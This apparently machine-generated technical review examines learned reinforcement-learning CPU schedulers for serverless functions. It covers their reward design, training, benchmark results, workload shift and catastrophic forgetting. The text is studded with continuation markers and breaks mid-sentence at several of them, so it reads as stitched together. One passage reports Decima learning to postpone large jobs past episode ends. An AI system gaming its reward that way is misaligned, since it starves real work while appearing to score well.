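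Discounting prevents this. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return becomes

−Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

The first term is fixed, and the rest is higher when pressure is low, especially early on. The policy therefore has something to learn, but its horizon may be short. Zhao and colleagues don't give their discount factor. At 0.99, the value Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, a potential 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. If each step is a 20-millisecond placement round, 100 steps take only two seconds, while the backlogs in these experiments last for minutes.

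The formula closely resembles potential-based reward shaping, a standard technique that adds γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to an existing reward to speed up learning. From a given starting state, this addition changes every policy's return by the same constant, so it does not change which policy is best, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The scheduler has no other reward, so if Zhao and colleagues had included the γ, every policy would have earned the same return and the scheduler would have had nothing to learn.

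A more practical problem is that the logarithms give the policy only a weak incentive to shorten very long queues, where most of the waiting occurs. Suppose 1,000 functions are waiting, spread evenly over 50 cores. Reducing the number to 900 gives a reward of about 0.018, while reducing it from 100 to zero gives about 2.5, more than 100 times as much. By Little's law, both reductions save the same amount of waiting, 100 seconds in total for every second they last. The researchers took logarithms so that no single term would dominate during a burst. The weak incentive might have contributed to the latency policy's poor results, though no experiment tested this.

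### The runtime reward

Runtime is known only when a function finishes, so the runtime policy also needs a substitute. Zhao and colleagues chose preemptions:

P = 4 × (preemptions in this step / number of cores) + imbalance

r = −ln(1 + P)

The imbalance formula is the same as before, with its weights reduced to 0.2 and 0.05. With even queues on 50 cores, a step with 25 preemptions earns −1.12 and a step with none earns −0.05. These rewards don't cancel, because each one measures the level of pressure rather than the change in it.

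The reward formula doesn't include runtime, though. A policy can earn close to the maximum by always letting functions run to completion, which is nearly FIFO. The formula also leaves out some delays. If a function stops to read a file and then waits in a queue before it can continue, its runtime grows without any preemption.

### Training, and the time each decision takes

Zhao and colleagues trained on the real server, using the arrival times of 8,285 functions from the first two minutes of a day in the Azure records. They replaced the customers' programs with Fibonacci calculations that matched the recorded running times. Training one policy took 50 episodes of 6 to 8 minutes each, or 5 to 7 hours in total. They repeated the training with five random seeds, and both the reward and the measured performance levelled off within 50 episodes. They say the training time is spent only once, which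 is true only if the policy never needs retraining.

Functions arrive for two minutes, faster than 50 cores can finish them, so an episode lasts several times that long. The policy therefore trained on a machine that built up a large backlog and then slowly cleared it with no new work arriving.

Every episode also replayed the same arrivals. Mao and colleagues explain that a burst of large jobs lowers the reward whatever the controller does, and that comparing episodes with identical arrivals removes this noise. But they used many different arrival sequences, while Zhao and colleagues used one. The controller could memorize that one fairly easily, because the running totals in the state show how far the episode has progressed.

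Decima's training shows why this can be harmful. When episodes ended at a predictable time, Decima could learn to postpone large jobs until after the end, when they no longer incurred a penalty. In continuous use, some jobs never ran as a result. Mao and colleagues fixed this by ending episodes at random times. The serverless scheduler cannot identify large functions in advance, so it could not learn to postpone them in exactly this way, but its training had no similar protection.

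Each placement took about 135 microseconds, with less than 1 microsecond spent on communication and the rest on inference (running the network). Placements took up 0.4% of the workload's total time. Running the network on a graphics processor made placement 2.57 times slower, because preparing and transferring such small calculations took longer than doing them.

The accounts of batching conflict. In the description of the design, one batched inference assigns all the functions that arrived in a 20-millisecond window. In the measurements of overhead, each function requires its own inference, with a batch size of one, "matching the inference pattern used during evaluation". If the inferences run one after another, 147 functions fill the window:

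20 ms / 0.13517 ms ≈ 148.0, rounded down from 147.96 to 147 complete placements.

That is about 7,400 functions a second. The training workload averaged 69 a second, or 1.4 per window, so new arrivals alone would rarely cause trouble, but rebalancing might. If 20 cores each gave up 10 functions, Core_Net would need about 27 milliseconds to place them, which is longer than the window. A true batch would be faster, but the network chooses a core based on the machine's state, so unless something updates the queue lengths between choices, it would send every function in the batch to the same core. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they avoid this.

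They also argue that batching helps the scheduler recognize bursts, and give the example of 100 functions in one window. Their tests probably contained no such burst. They followed earlier studies, including the 2024 one by Zhao and colleagues, in reducing the number of functions by a factor of 100 and spacing the calls evenly within each minute, which removes most bursts shorter than a minute.

### Results on new workloads

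Zhao and colleagues then froze the policies, turned exploration off and tested them on six other workloads. The first three again used Fibonacci calculations:

- Workload 1 has 8,627 functions from midnight on the day after the training data.
- Workload 2 has 9,463 functions from noon on the training day.
- Workload 3 has 18,155 functions from four minutes of an evening eight days after Workload 1.

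Workloads 4, 5 and 6 have the same arrivals but mix three kinds of function. Seventy per cent do calculations, 20% read and write large amounts of memory, and 10% pause briefly and read a file.

The comparison included six other schedulers, of which CFS, EEVDF and FIFO are general-purpose. Hybrid, from the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, starts every function on a group of FIFO cores and moves any that exceed a time limit to a group running CFS. *SFS* (2022) also starts functions in FIFO-like turns and leaves unfinished ones to CFS. ALPS is another scheduler designed for serverless functions. The researchers rewrote all six in sched_ext to make the comparison fair, so the results for "CFS" and "EEVDF" don't come from the kernel's own versions.

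They plotted distributions for Workload 1, where the latency policy started nearly all functions within a few seconds and the runtime policy's results overlapped FIFO's. They didn't show the same plots for Workloads 2 and 3. They reported full figures for the mixed workloads, averaged over five runs. In the table below, latency is the total for all functions, in seconds, and cost is total runtime as a multiple of the CFS figure.

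| Scheduler | Workload 4: latency | Cost | Workload 5: latency | Cost | Workload 6: latency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 173 | 1.00 | 252 | 1.00 | 733 | 1.00 |
| EEVDF | 168 | 1.01 | 247 | 1.00 | 732 | 1.00 |
| ALPS | 567 | 0.98 | 833 | 0.97 | 2,391 | 0.96 |
| Learned, latency | 14,524 | 1.47 | 16,288 | 1.24 | 41,778 | 1.23 |
| Hybrid | 219,258 | 0.73 | 325,889 | 0.75 | 925,879 | 0.68 |
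| Learned, intermediate | 194,694 | 0.69 | 284,653 | 0.70 | 762,273 | 0.65 |
| SFS | 541,086 | 0.40 | 870,321 | 0.37 | 2,294,877 | 0.37 |
| FIFO | 631,506 | 0.36 | 985,991 | 0.34 | 2,556,550 | 0.36 |
| Learned, runtime | 657,675 | 0.33 | 1,022,983 | 0.31 | 2,559,328 | 0.32 |

The intermediate policy did best against its closest rival, Hybrid, beating it on all three workloads with 11% to 18% less latency and 5% to 7% lower cost. It is only partly learned, because the researchers kept the runtime policy's learned placement but set the preemption controls by hand. These controls are the time slice and a limit on the total number of preemptions in an episode. By varying both, the researchers obtained a range of compromises between latency and cost without retraining, which is useful for an operator.

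The runtime policy cost 9% to 11% less than FIFO, with up to 4% more latency. All of its cost advantage came from functions that read files. Under this version of FIFO, a function that had finished reading went to the back of a queue that was often very long. The learned policy could send it to a less busy core. File-reading functions accounted for about 79% of all runtime, and they took 12% to 15% longer under FIFO. FIFO was 2% to 11% better on the other two kinds of function. Letting functions rejoin at the front of the queue might bring much of the same gain without a neural network, but nobody tested this.

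The latency policy did worse than CFS on both measures in every mixed workload. On Workload 4, its total latency was 84 times as high, and it cost 47% more. The average function waited 1.7 seconds for its first turn, compared with 0.02 seconds under CFS. Batching explains very little of this delay, since waiting for the next 20-millisecond window adds only about 0.01 seconds per function.

Queue order is a more likely cause. A new function joins the back of a core's queue, and neither network can change that. With 100 functions ahead of it, it could wait 0.8 seconds even if each ran for only 8 milliseconds. CFS gives a new function its first turn almost at once. Very short slices also interrupt functions more often, which would help explain the higher cost. If this explanation is right, more training would not fix the problem, because the design lacks an action for changing the queue order.

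Zhao and colleagues are more positive. They call the learned schedulers "competitive" with CFS, EEVDF and FIFO in their abstract, and write in a caption for Workload 1 that the latency policy "closely tracks" the low-latency group. In the detailed results, they acknowledge that it fails to match CFS, EEVDF and ALPS on latency and has a higher runtime. They correctly stress that its latency is less than a tenth of Hybrid's, FIFO's or SFS's, but those schedulers are much cheaper, and CFS beats the learned policy without any such trade-off. On these workloads, "competitive" fairly describes the other two policies but not the latency policy.

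Customers may care most about how soon they receive an answer. The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues measured this as turnaround, latency plus runtime, but the 2026 paper does not report it. For Workload 4, adding total latency to total runtime and dividing by the number of functions gives an average turnaround of 24 seconds under CFS, 37 under the latency policy, 39 under the intermediate policy, 43 under Hybrid, 82 under FIFO and 84 under the runtime policy. A provider could still offer the cheaper policies for work that isn't urgent.

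Completion times showed a similar pattern. In a separate comparison, CFS finished 99% of functions in 359 seconds, the intermediate policy in 362, the runtime policy in 377, the latency policy in 413 and Hybrid in 422. The researchers also used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to check how evenly each scheduler spread the waiting. The learned policies' coefficients were within the range of the others. This is some evidence that the policies didn't succeed by neglecting a few functions, although the coefficient doesn't show the longest wait.

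The largest gap in the experiments is the lack of a comparison with a simple hand-written placement rule, one that sends each function to the shortest queue and keeps the intermediate policy's time slices, preemption limit and rebalancing thresholds. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning CFS could not produce the same range of compromises, because CFS places and preempts tasks differently. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that placement has to be learned. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the gain over Hybrid comes from the hand-set preemption controls, the rebalancing rule or the network.

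### From a short test to continuous use

The researchers write that serverless machines run for weeks or months, but their tests used arrival periods of a few minutes. All the arrivals came from the same Azure records, and the policies stayed frozen. The results therefore support moving a policy to another time of day, another day or a different mix of functions. They provide no evidence about another provider's traffic or about a policy that keeps learning while it runs.

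A backlog that always clears is also an easier test than a continuous stream of work. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that when queues can grow without limit, controllers trained directly to keep them short often became unstable and let them keep growing. To address this, they changed both the reward and how the state represents long queues. The serverless tests could not reveal such a failure because each one stopped sending functions after a few minutes.

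The running totals of latency, runtime, preemptions and finished functions create a more specific risk, because Zhao and colleagues describe no reset for them. The team takes the logarithm of the number of finished functions and divides the other three totals by fixed numbers, which they say keeps the inputs within a bounded range. That works in a short episode, but on a server that stays on, the inputs keep growing with the totals.

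A day of traffic like Workload 4 would contain 720 two-minute periods. If runtime kept accumulating at the same rate, the runtime input would end the day 720 times as high as after one period, while the logarithm of the number finished would rise only from about 9 to 16. The network would then receive inputs unlike any in its training, known as out-of-distribution inputs, even if the workload had not changed. Its choices could become unreliable with no cause visible in the queues.

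Limited evidence suggests that moderate growth is harmless. Under the latency policy, total runtime was about three times as long on Workload 6 as on Workload 4, and the policy's behaviour stayed broadly the same. No test covered growth close to a factor of 720.

The code may contain a reset that the paper omits. If it doesn't, a simple fix is to have the scheduler supply totals for the last few seconds instead of totals since it started. Neither reward needs a lifetime total, since one uses the current queues and the other uses preemptions in the latest step. This change would require retraining the networks, because the inputs would have a different meaning.

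The intermediate policy needs another change before it can run continuously. Its limit on preemptions applies to each episode, and a live server has no episodes. An operator would have to set a limit per minute or per hour instead, then check whether the policy keeps its advantage over Hybrid.

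## How workloads shift, and why mistakes persist

A scheduler in continuous use, unlike the serverless policies in their short tests, will eventually encounter workload shift, a change in workload that makes operating conditions differ from those in training. Some shifts do little harm, but others leave a backlog of tasks that slows the machine long after the cause has gone and distorts what the controller learns.

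### Four forms of shift

Abrupt shifts are the easiest to see. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues, 2026) compares eight public sets of cloud records. In Microsoft Azure's 2019 records, requests per minute across the whole platform never rose above twice their average, but in Azure's 2021 records they peaked at 25 times the average. At Globus, a scientific computing service whose users submit work in large batches, the peak was 310 times the average.

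The load on individual functions varied much more than the calm 2019 total suggests. *Let's Trace It* (2022) sorts 528 of the busiest functions in those records by how their load changed over time. Only 32.5% were steady. Another 37.5% fluctuated in short bursts, 22.5% had occasional extreme spikes, and 7.5% jumped to a new level for several minutes. These swings partly cancel out across a platform, but a single server runs too few functions for this to help much.

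Some abrupt workload shifts happen on dates that operators know in advance. During Alibaba's Double 11 sale, transactions can reach ten times their ordinary level, according to *Practice of Alibaba Cloud on Elastic Resource Provisioning for Large-scale Microservices Cluster* (2023). A controller can't prepare for the sale unless someone adds the date to its state.

Gradual shifts are harder to notice. In *Borg*, Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) compared one Google cluster in May 2011 with eight in May 2019. The clusters were about the same size, but jobs arrived 3.7 times as fast and the number of tasks to schedule had grown sevenfold. Task lengths also drift. Akbari and colleagues found that the median request took 140 milliseconds in Azure's 2019 records and between 2 and 32 milliseconds in five later sets. Some of that difference comes from comparing different providers rather than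 different years. Within Azure, though, short requests had become shorter and long ones longer by 2021, with the median falling from 140 to 31 milliseconds and the mean rising from 0.8 to 3.3 seconds.

This kind of drift can make some of a controller's options nearly useless. The two longest fixed time slices available to Slice_Net are 390 and 1,633 milliseconds. In Huawei's 2025 records, 95% of requests finish within 249 milliseconds, so choosing between those two slices would affect fewer than one request in 20.

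Recurring shifts in workload mostly follow a daily cycle. Traffic falls by 69% from the daily peak to the overnight low on IBM's platform, by 55% on Huawei's and by only 16% in Azure's 2019 records. In an Alibaba system described in *Complexity at Scale* (2025), calls between services rise by 80% from trough to peak. *How Does It Function?* (Joosen, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) reports strong cycles of 24, 12 and 8 hours in Huawei's records, which span more than seven months. In many cases, extending these cycles forward predicted requests better than neural networks did, so a controller may not need a complex model to anticipate recurring shifts.

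A small number of requests can still involve a lot of work. At Globus, average running time peaked at about 11:00, when requests were few. A controller that treated few requests as a sign of light load would misjudge the load when each request needed the most work.

Finally, some of the workload is new. Of the 74,347 functions in Azure's 2019 records, 45,564 (61%) were not present for the full two weeks. But a new function may behave much like an old one, and the heaviest traffic is more stable. Joosen and colleagues found that only 25 different functions appeared in the daily top 20 on Huawei's public platform over two weeks. The main danger is a mixture of tasks that produces inputs unlike the training data, and a gradual shift can produce those too, if it goes far enough.

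### Fast and slow shifts

In *Priority-Aware Scheduler for Serverless Functions Provision and Load Balancing*, Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) distinguish hourly changes in user activity from quarterly changes caused by software updates. They prefer hand-written rules, partly because learned methods need frequent retraining. Whether an hour is too short for a learned controller to adapt depends on its convergence time, the time training takes to settle on a good policy for one unchanging workload.

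In Hamadanian and colleagues' simulated request proxy, the agent needed 728,000 decisions to converge, which takes just over four days at one decision every 500 milliseconds.

| Change | Duration | Multiple of the proxy's convergence time |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in load | 5 minutes | 0.0008 |
| A daily cycle | 24 hours | 0.24 |
| Time between forced operating-system upgrades on a Google machine | About a month | 7 |
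| Time between Google's two sets of records | 8 years | About 700 |

If the workload shifts much faster than the controller converges, the controller trains on a mixture of workloads and has to find one policy for all of them. If shifts are slower than convergence, it has time to adapt to each workload but may lose what it learned for the previous one, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Hamadanian and colleagues cycled through three workloads at two speeds. One network, whose inputs included arrival rates and job sizes, performed well when the workload changed every six minutes and badly when it changed every four days. Slow, smooth changes in the arrival rate also caused problems. A controller that kept training after it had finished exploring still performed best at the arrival rates that occurred while it was converging.

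The same shift can therefore be fast for one controller and slow for another. A kernel scheduler that made a decision every 20 milliseconds would make 728,000 decisions in about four hours, close to the 5 to 7 hours that Zhao and colleagues needed. The change between day and night workloads would be slow for such a scheduler.

### Why small shifts matter near full load

Suppose one queue feeds a server that completes 100 tasks a second on average. If arrivals and task lengths are random in the way that the simplest textbook model assumes, the mean response time is

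1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the rate at which the server can complete tasks and λ is the rate at which they arrive. At 80 arrivals a second, this gives 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. At 95 it gives 200. A 19% rise in arrivals has quadrupled the response time.

A controller's mistakes follow the same formula. Suppose its needless preemptions and migrations waste 4% of the server's capacity, so that μ falls from 100 to 96:

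| Arrivals per second | Mean response time | With 4% of capacity wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17 ms | 18 ms |
| 80 | 50 ms | 63 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 1,000 ms |

Nobody would notice the waste at 40 arrivals a second, but at 95 the same policy makes the system five times slower. Testing under light load therefore gives very little information about how a controller will behave at the daily peak.

Above full load, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing. Ten minutes at 110 arrivals a second leave 6,000 tasks waiting. If arrivals then drop to 80 a second, the server clears 20 more tasks a second than it receives, so the queue takes five minutes to empty. During those five minutes, 24,000 more tasks arrive and have to wait, even though the overload has ended. If arrivals drop only to 95 a second, clearing the queue takes 20 minutes.

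A bad policy can stop the queue from clearing. The proxy simulated by Hamadanian and colleagues waits at most 300 milliseconds before duplicating a slow request, unless the controller turns duplication off. Once the queues are long enough, every request takes longer than that, so the proxy duplicates all of them. In the example above, 80 arrivals a second would become 160 units of work a second for a server that can do 100, so the queue would keep growing even after the surge ended. Only turning duplication off would drain it, and while the controller is trying to learn that, it keeps reaching queue lengths it has not encountered before. In some training runs without a safeguard, queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs and the controller never learned a working policy.

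A workload change can cause failures even without overload. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulated a load balancer with ten servers and abruptly changed its workload three times. They increased the share of small requests, then doubled the arrival rate, then shuffled the servers' speeds. After every change, the existing policy quickly let the longest queue grow past 100 requests, the limit they had set for safe operation. Assuming the minimum request size stayed the same, the first change made the average request about 14% smaller, so the policy failed even though there was less work to do.

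### What a backlog does to learning

In the two-core example, the reward is the negative of the number of unfinished tasks. Two minutes into the ten-minute surge, 1,200 tasks are waiting, and two minutes after it ends, 3,600 are waiting. An excellent decision at the later moment therefore gets a much worse reward than a poor one at the earlier moment.

Including queue lengths in the state solves part of this problem, because training can then compare decisions made with similar backlogs. It doesn't account for arrivals after the decision, so a good action followed by a burst can have a lower return than a bad one followed by a quiet spell.

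Policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, use a baseline to judge whether a return was good. They change the network's parameters in the direction

E[∇ log π(a|s) × (Q(s,a) − b(s))],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s,a) is the return after taking it, and b(s) is the baseline. The symbol ∇ marks the direction that would increase the quantity after it, and E is an average over experience. Actions that beat the baseline become more likely. The usual baseline is the average return from state s, whatever arrives next.

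Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, replaced it with one that also depends on the arrivals:

b(s,z) = E[Q(s,a,z)], averaged over actions a chosen by π.

Here z is the whole sequence of arrivals from that moment on. The controller can't use z when it acts, because those arrivals haven't occurred yet. But training happens afterwards, when the record of the episode contains them.

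Suppose action A is always better than action B by 20, and light and heavy spells of arrivals are equally likely to follow. If the policy picks A and B equally often, the usual baseline is −310. The new baseline is −110 for the light spell and −510 for the heavy one.

| What happened | Return | Return minus usual baseline | Return minus input-dependent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then light arrivals | −100 | +210 | +10 |
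| B, then light arrivals | −120 | +190 | −10 |
| A, then heavy arrivals | −500 | −190 | +10 |
| B, then heavy arrivals | −520 | −210 | −10 |

With the usual baseline, B looks excellent in light traffic and A looks terrible in heavy traffic. Over many episodes, A still averages +10 and B −10, so training is unbiased but very noisy. An action would need about 400 samples before the random error in its average shrank to 10, the size of the real effect, whereas the input-dependent baseline gives the right answer every time.

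It also leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. For any fixed s and z, the baseline contributes

b(s,z) × Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s,z) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. This step requires that the choice of action doesn't affect the arrivals.

The first test was a simulated load balancer with two equal servers, where the best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue. With the usual baseline, the controller struggled to learn even this policy. The new baseline cut the variance of the learning signal by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%. In a harder simulation, with ten servers of different speeds at 90% load, the controller did worse than the hand-written heuristic when trained with the usual baseline and better when trained with the new one.

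The baseline b(s,z) is hard to estimate because z can be very long. Mao and colleagues found that a network that took the whole sequence as input brought no significant improvement. Running the same arrivals several times worked better, with some runs used to fit the baseline and the others to improve the policy. This is easy in a simulator or with recorded arrivals, but a live system never receives the same traffic twice.

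This limit probably explains why only some later systems have used the idea. Decima's designers trained it in simulation and compared episodes with identical arrivals. Hamadanian and colleagues wanted a controller that could learn on a live system, and used the ordinary baseline. Their controller's inputs include recent arrival rates, which help it detect a burst in progress but not one that starts just after a decision. Zhao and colleagues' scheduler learns Q-values and has no such baseline, although replaying the same arrivals in every episode removed much of the noise.

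The assumption that arrivals don't depend on the controller's actions can also fail. If customers resend requests that take too long, a bad action creates extra arrivals. If the baseline treated those arrivals as unrelated to the controller's actions, the controller would not be penalized for some of the harm it had caused.

### Shifts that do not come from users

A controller's environment can change even when its users' behavior doesn't. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a kernel or driver update can make training data stale. For example, if a new driver halves the time that tasks wait for storage, tasks return to the run queue sooner and in different groups, but the policy still acts on the old timings. Saxena, Chen and colleagues don't measure how often updates cause this, but Tirmazi and colleagues report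 that each Google machine undergoes a forced operating-system upgrade about once a month.

Hardware changes more slowly. Google's 2011 records cover three hardware platforms and its 2019 records cover seven, although the later records cover eight clusters instead of one. A policy that has learned the old machine's speeds will keep running without any error message on a new machine with the same number of cores. This can make the new machine riskier than one that obviously needs a new neural network.

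Other controllers are a less obvious source of change. By 2019 Google had added Autopilot, which predicts each job's resource use and adjusts its limits automatically, so a cluster scheduler now works with changing limits. On a single machine, suppose a learned scheduler packs tasks onto a few cores to make better use of their caches. An agent like the one built by Wang and colleagues could then lend out the idle cores, leaving the scheduler short of cores when the next burst of work arrives. Each controller would have changed the conditions the other was trained for, without either malfunctioning.

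There is little evidence on such interactions. Saxena and colleagues warn that even guardrails could trigger each other, with each correction causing the next violation, so that the system swings back and forth. They raise this as an open problem and report no experiment on it. Input-dependent baselines wouldn't help, because the second controller's reaction depends on what the first one does.

### The gap between simulator and live system

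A controller trained in a simulator faces different conditions from its first day of use, partly because the workload differs. Hamadanian and colleagues trained proxy controllers on day-long records from three services and tested each on all three. Performance dropped whenever the training and test workloads differed, even for two that were quite similar. Training and testing used the same simulator, so inaccurate simulation can't explain the drop.

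A real machine has slowdowns that a simulator may leave out, such as when a task loses its cached data by migrating, or when two tasks compete for memory. If migration doesn't slow tasks down in the simulator, training won't discourage the controller from moving them too often.

The records that drive a simulator also have gaps. *Serverless in the Wild* (2020), which introduced Azure's 2019 records, warns that they count requests by the minute, so shorter intervals can't be reconstructed. Suppose 6,000 requests arrive in a minute at a server that can handle 120 a second. If they are spread evenly, there is almost no waiting. If they all arrive in the first ten seconds, 4,800 are waiting at the end of the burst, and the last one waits 40 seconds. The record shows 6,000 requests for that minute in both cases. Joosen and colleagues compared counts by the second and by the minute for ten busy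 Huawei functions, and three were clearly burstier by the second.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the missing overheads by training on a real server, but they filled in the missing timings by spacing arrivals evenly, which was the least demanding option.

Training on a wide mixture of simulated workloads only partly closes the gap. Mao and colleagues, who made the three abrupt changes to a load balancer, argue that no offline training can cover every possible change, and that a policy trained on a mixture performs worse than one fitted to the current workload. Decima's results with mixed arrival rates fit the second point. Mao and colleagues propose continuing to train on the live system, where every exploratory mistake delays a real request.

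## Adapting to a new workload without forgetting the old

A controller that keeps training on a live system can adjust to workloads its designers never simulated, but each adjustment may overwrite an earlier one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If training on the night workload erases what the controller learned during the day, it will perform badly every morning until it relearns the day workload.

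To adapt to a new workload without forgetting the old one, a controller has to detect that the workload has changed, explore once if the workload is new, store the policy it learns and recall that policy when the workload returns. Detecting the change and storing one policy without damaging another are the hard parts, because real systems provide only noisy measurements. The task would be fairly easy if every workload came with a label such as "day" or "night".

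### Why a neural network forgets and a table does not

Suppose a controller decides whether to preempt a task, using a tiny network:

score = w₀ + w₁x

The input x is 0 by day and 1 at night, and the controller preempts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). At first w₀ = −2 and w₁ = 0, so it preempts 12% of the time, day and night. In this example, that rate is right for the day, but 88%, a score of +2, would be better at night.

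Now the controller trains on night-time decisions only. Both weights contribute equally to the night score, so training raises them by the same amount, to w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 2. The night score reaches +2, as intended. But the day score depends on w₀ alone, so it also rises, from −2 to 0. The next day, the controller will preempt 50% of the time, although no daytime experience supported the change.

A table would hold one probability for the day and another for the night, so training at night would change only the night entry. But for ten queues that each hold between 0 and 50 tasks, a table would need about 10¹⁷ entries, and experience with one combination of queue lengths would not help with a nearly identical one. A network can generalize because different inputs share weights, but this sharing also causes it to forget.

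The network in this example has enough capacity for both workloads. With w₀ = −2 and w₁ = 4 it would be right both by day and at night, and training on a mixture of day and night decisions would lead to those weights. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern outside computer systems, with a simulated car that had to park at four different angles. When they trained an on-policy controller on one angle after another, it lost most of its ability at the first angle soon after moving to the second. When they picked an angle at random for each attempt, it learned all four about as well as it had learned each one separately, which shows that the order of training caused the forgetting, not a lack of capacity.

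### Separate experts for a request proxy

In 2022, Hamadanian and colleagues tested several remedies on their simulated request proxy, using arrival times and job sizes recorded at a large web service on one day in 2018. The proxy sends each request to the shortest of ten server queues. One job in ten, chosen at random, takes ten times as long as it should. When the proxy duplicates a slow request, it uses whichever answer arrives first.

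The controller either turns duplication off or sets the timeout, the wait before sending a duplicate, to 3, 10, 30, 60, 100 or 300 milliseconds. Suppose a job that normally takes 20 milliseconds is going to take 200. With a timeout of 30 milliseconds and an idle server, a duplicate will probably finish 50 milliseconds after the original job started. With a timeout of 3 milliseconds, the proxy would duplicate every job of that size and double the load. The best timeout therefore depends on the arrival rate, the job sizes and the current queues. The reward is minus the 95th-percentile latency in each 500-millisecond window, and a safeguard turns duplication off when a queue gets too long.

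To detect changes, Hamadanian and colleagues trained a classifier to tell workloads apart by arrival rate and job sizes, features they chose using their knowledge of the system. The classifier's output also determined when the controller explored. A controller that explored only at the start failed on workloads that appeared later, while one that explored once for each workload found a good policy for each.

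One approach for storage gives each workload its own network, called an expert. A classifier selects which expert acts, and only that expert trains. Experience from the night-time workload never reaches the daytime network, so it can't overwrite what that network has learned.

When three workloads alternated, each lasting about four days at a time, the experts did much better than a single network. The single network's inputs included the arrival rate and job sizes, but these didn't help because they stayed within one workload's range for days at a time, so nothing in training pushed the network to distinguish that workload from the others.

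When the workload changed every six minutes, experts that also received these inputs did as well as the single network, but no better. Without the inputs, the experts did worse because the classifier relied on slightly old measurements and often selected the wrong expert. Experts with the inputs did well at both rates of change because each learned to handle the decisions sent to it by mistake.

Hamadanian and colleagues report that a detector can be wrong 10% of the time without degrading performance. This is encouraging, but the distribution of errors probably matters. Scattered errors give each expert a little irrelevant experience. If the detector consistently confused the same two workloads, one expert would train on both and the forgetting would return.

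The approach also worked in simulated video streaming, where the controller chose the picture quality for five groups of users with different network connections. Separate experts performed almost as well as controllers trained in advance for each group, while a single network did worse than a hand-written rule.

Experts for different workloads don't share what they learn, so even if a new workload is only a slightly busier version of an old one, its expert has to explore from scratch. Someone also has to decide how many workloads to distinguish.

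### Why replay buffers fail

Off-policy methods seem to offer a simpler solution, since a single network could keep training on a mixture of past workloads. The difficulty is choosing the mixture. Hamadanian and colleagues tried four kinds of replay buffer on three schedules:

- Three workloads take turns.
- Two workloads alternate for a long time, and then a new one appears.
- Three workloads alternate, but one of them disappears for a long time before returning.

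| Buffer | Where it does badly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | A new workload appears late | The new workload makes up a tiny share of the samples |
| Keep the latest million decisions | Three workloads take turns | Older workloads drop out of the buffer |
| Draw half from the whole history and half from recent decisions | A rare workload returns after a long absence | The recent half contains none of it, and the other half contains little |
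| Keep one buffer per workload and draw equally from each | A new workload appears late | It learns less well than the half-and-half buffer, for reasons the study doesn't explain |

The million-decision buffer fails because it covers only 5.8 days at two decisions a second. When three workloads take turns for 4.2 days each, a workload returns after an absence of 8.4 days, more than two and a half days after the buffer discarded the last of that workload's data.

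Nolle and colleagues saw a similar delay in their parking simulator. They also used a million-step buffer and changed the angle every 500,000 steps. Their off-policy controller kept its first skill through the first change and began to lose it around step 1,250,000, when data from the first angle had shrunk to a quarter of the buffer.

Training one network on several workloads causes another problem, because their rewards differ in size. Suppose latency is about 10 milliseconds under one workload and 500 under another. If the network's estimates are 10% too high for both, the errors are 1 and 50 milliseconds. Training minimizes the squared error, so the second error counts 2,500 times as much as the first. When Hamadanian and colleagues left the rewards unscaled, the controller did well on the high-latency workload at the expense of the others. They scaled the rewards before comparing the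 buffers.

A replay buffer doesn't remove the need to detect changes either. The controller still has to detect when to explore, and keeping a separate buffer for each workload requires the same labels as separate experts. The best buffer depends on a schedule that an operator can't know in advance, whereas the on-policy experts were more robust across schedules. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that no single method of continual learning is likely to perform well in every environment.

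### Detecting change in real traffic

Artificial rotations have clear boundaries, so Hamadanian and colleagues also used two recorded workloads that changed naturally. In one, the arrival rate rose and fell gradually over a day, and they stretched that day to last longer. Their detector was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters. It divided the day into periods of low, medium and high traffic, each with its own expert.

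The experts' tail latency was 22% better on average than that of a single on-policy network that trained continuously, and up to twice as good in places. However, the researchers fitted the detector to the same recording they used for the test. On a live system, the detector would have to use clusters from earlier traffic.

In the other recording, traffic jumped often between idle and busy. A single network trained often on both conditions, so forgetting should have been a minor problem. The experts still did better, mainly in idle periods. Latencies were so much larger in busy periods that they dominated the single network's training, and separate experts kept the two scales apart.

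*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) describes a way to detect changes without choosing features by hand. The method monitors states and rewards for a statistical change, keeps a separate table of Q-values for each environment, and reuses that table when the environment returns. It assumes that the environment jumps between a few fixed conditions and that the pattern of changes is known. These assumptions are reasonable for a system that alternates between two known modes, but not for most servers.

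Hamadanian and colleagues tested a more general method, model-based change-point detection (MBCD), which learns to predict the next state from the present state and action. When its predictions start to fail, it treats this as a change in the environment and either switches to another model and policy or creates new ones. With its default settings, it created hundreds of models. After the researchers adjusted it to create about as many as their own detector, it failed to outperform even the single on-policy network on the gradual recording.

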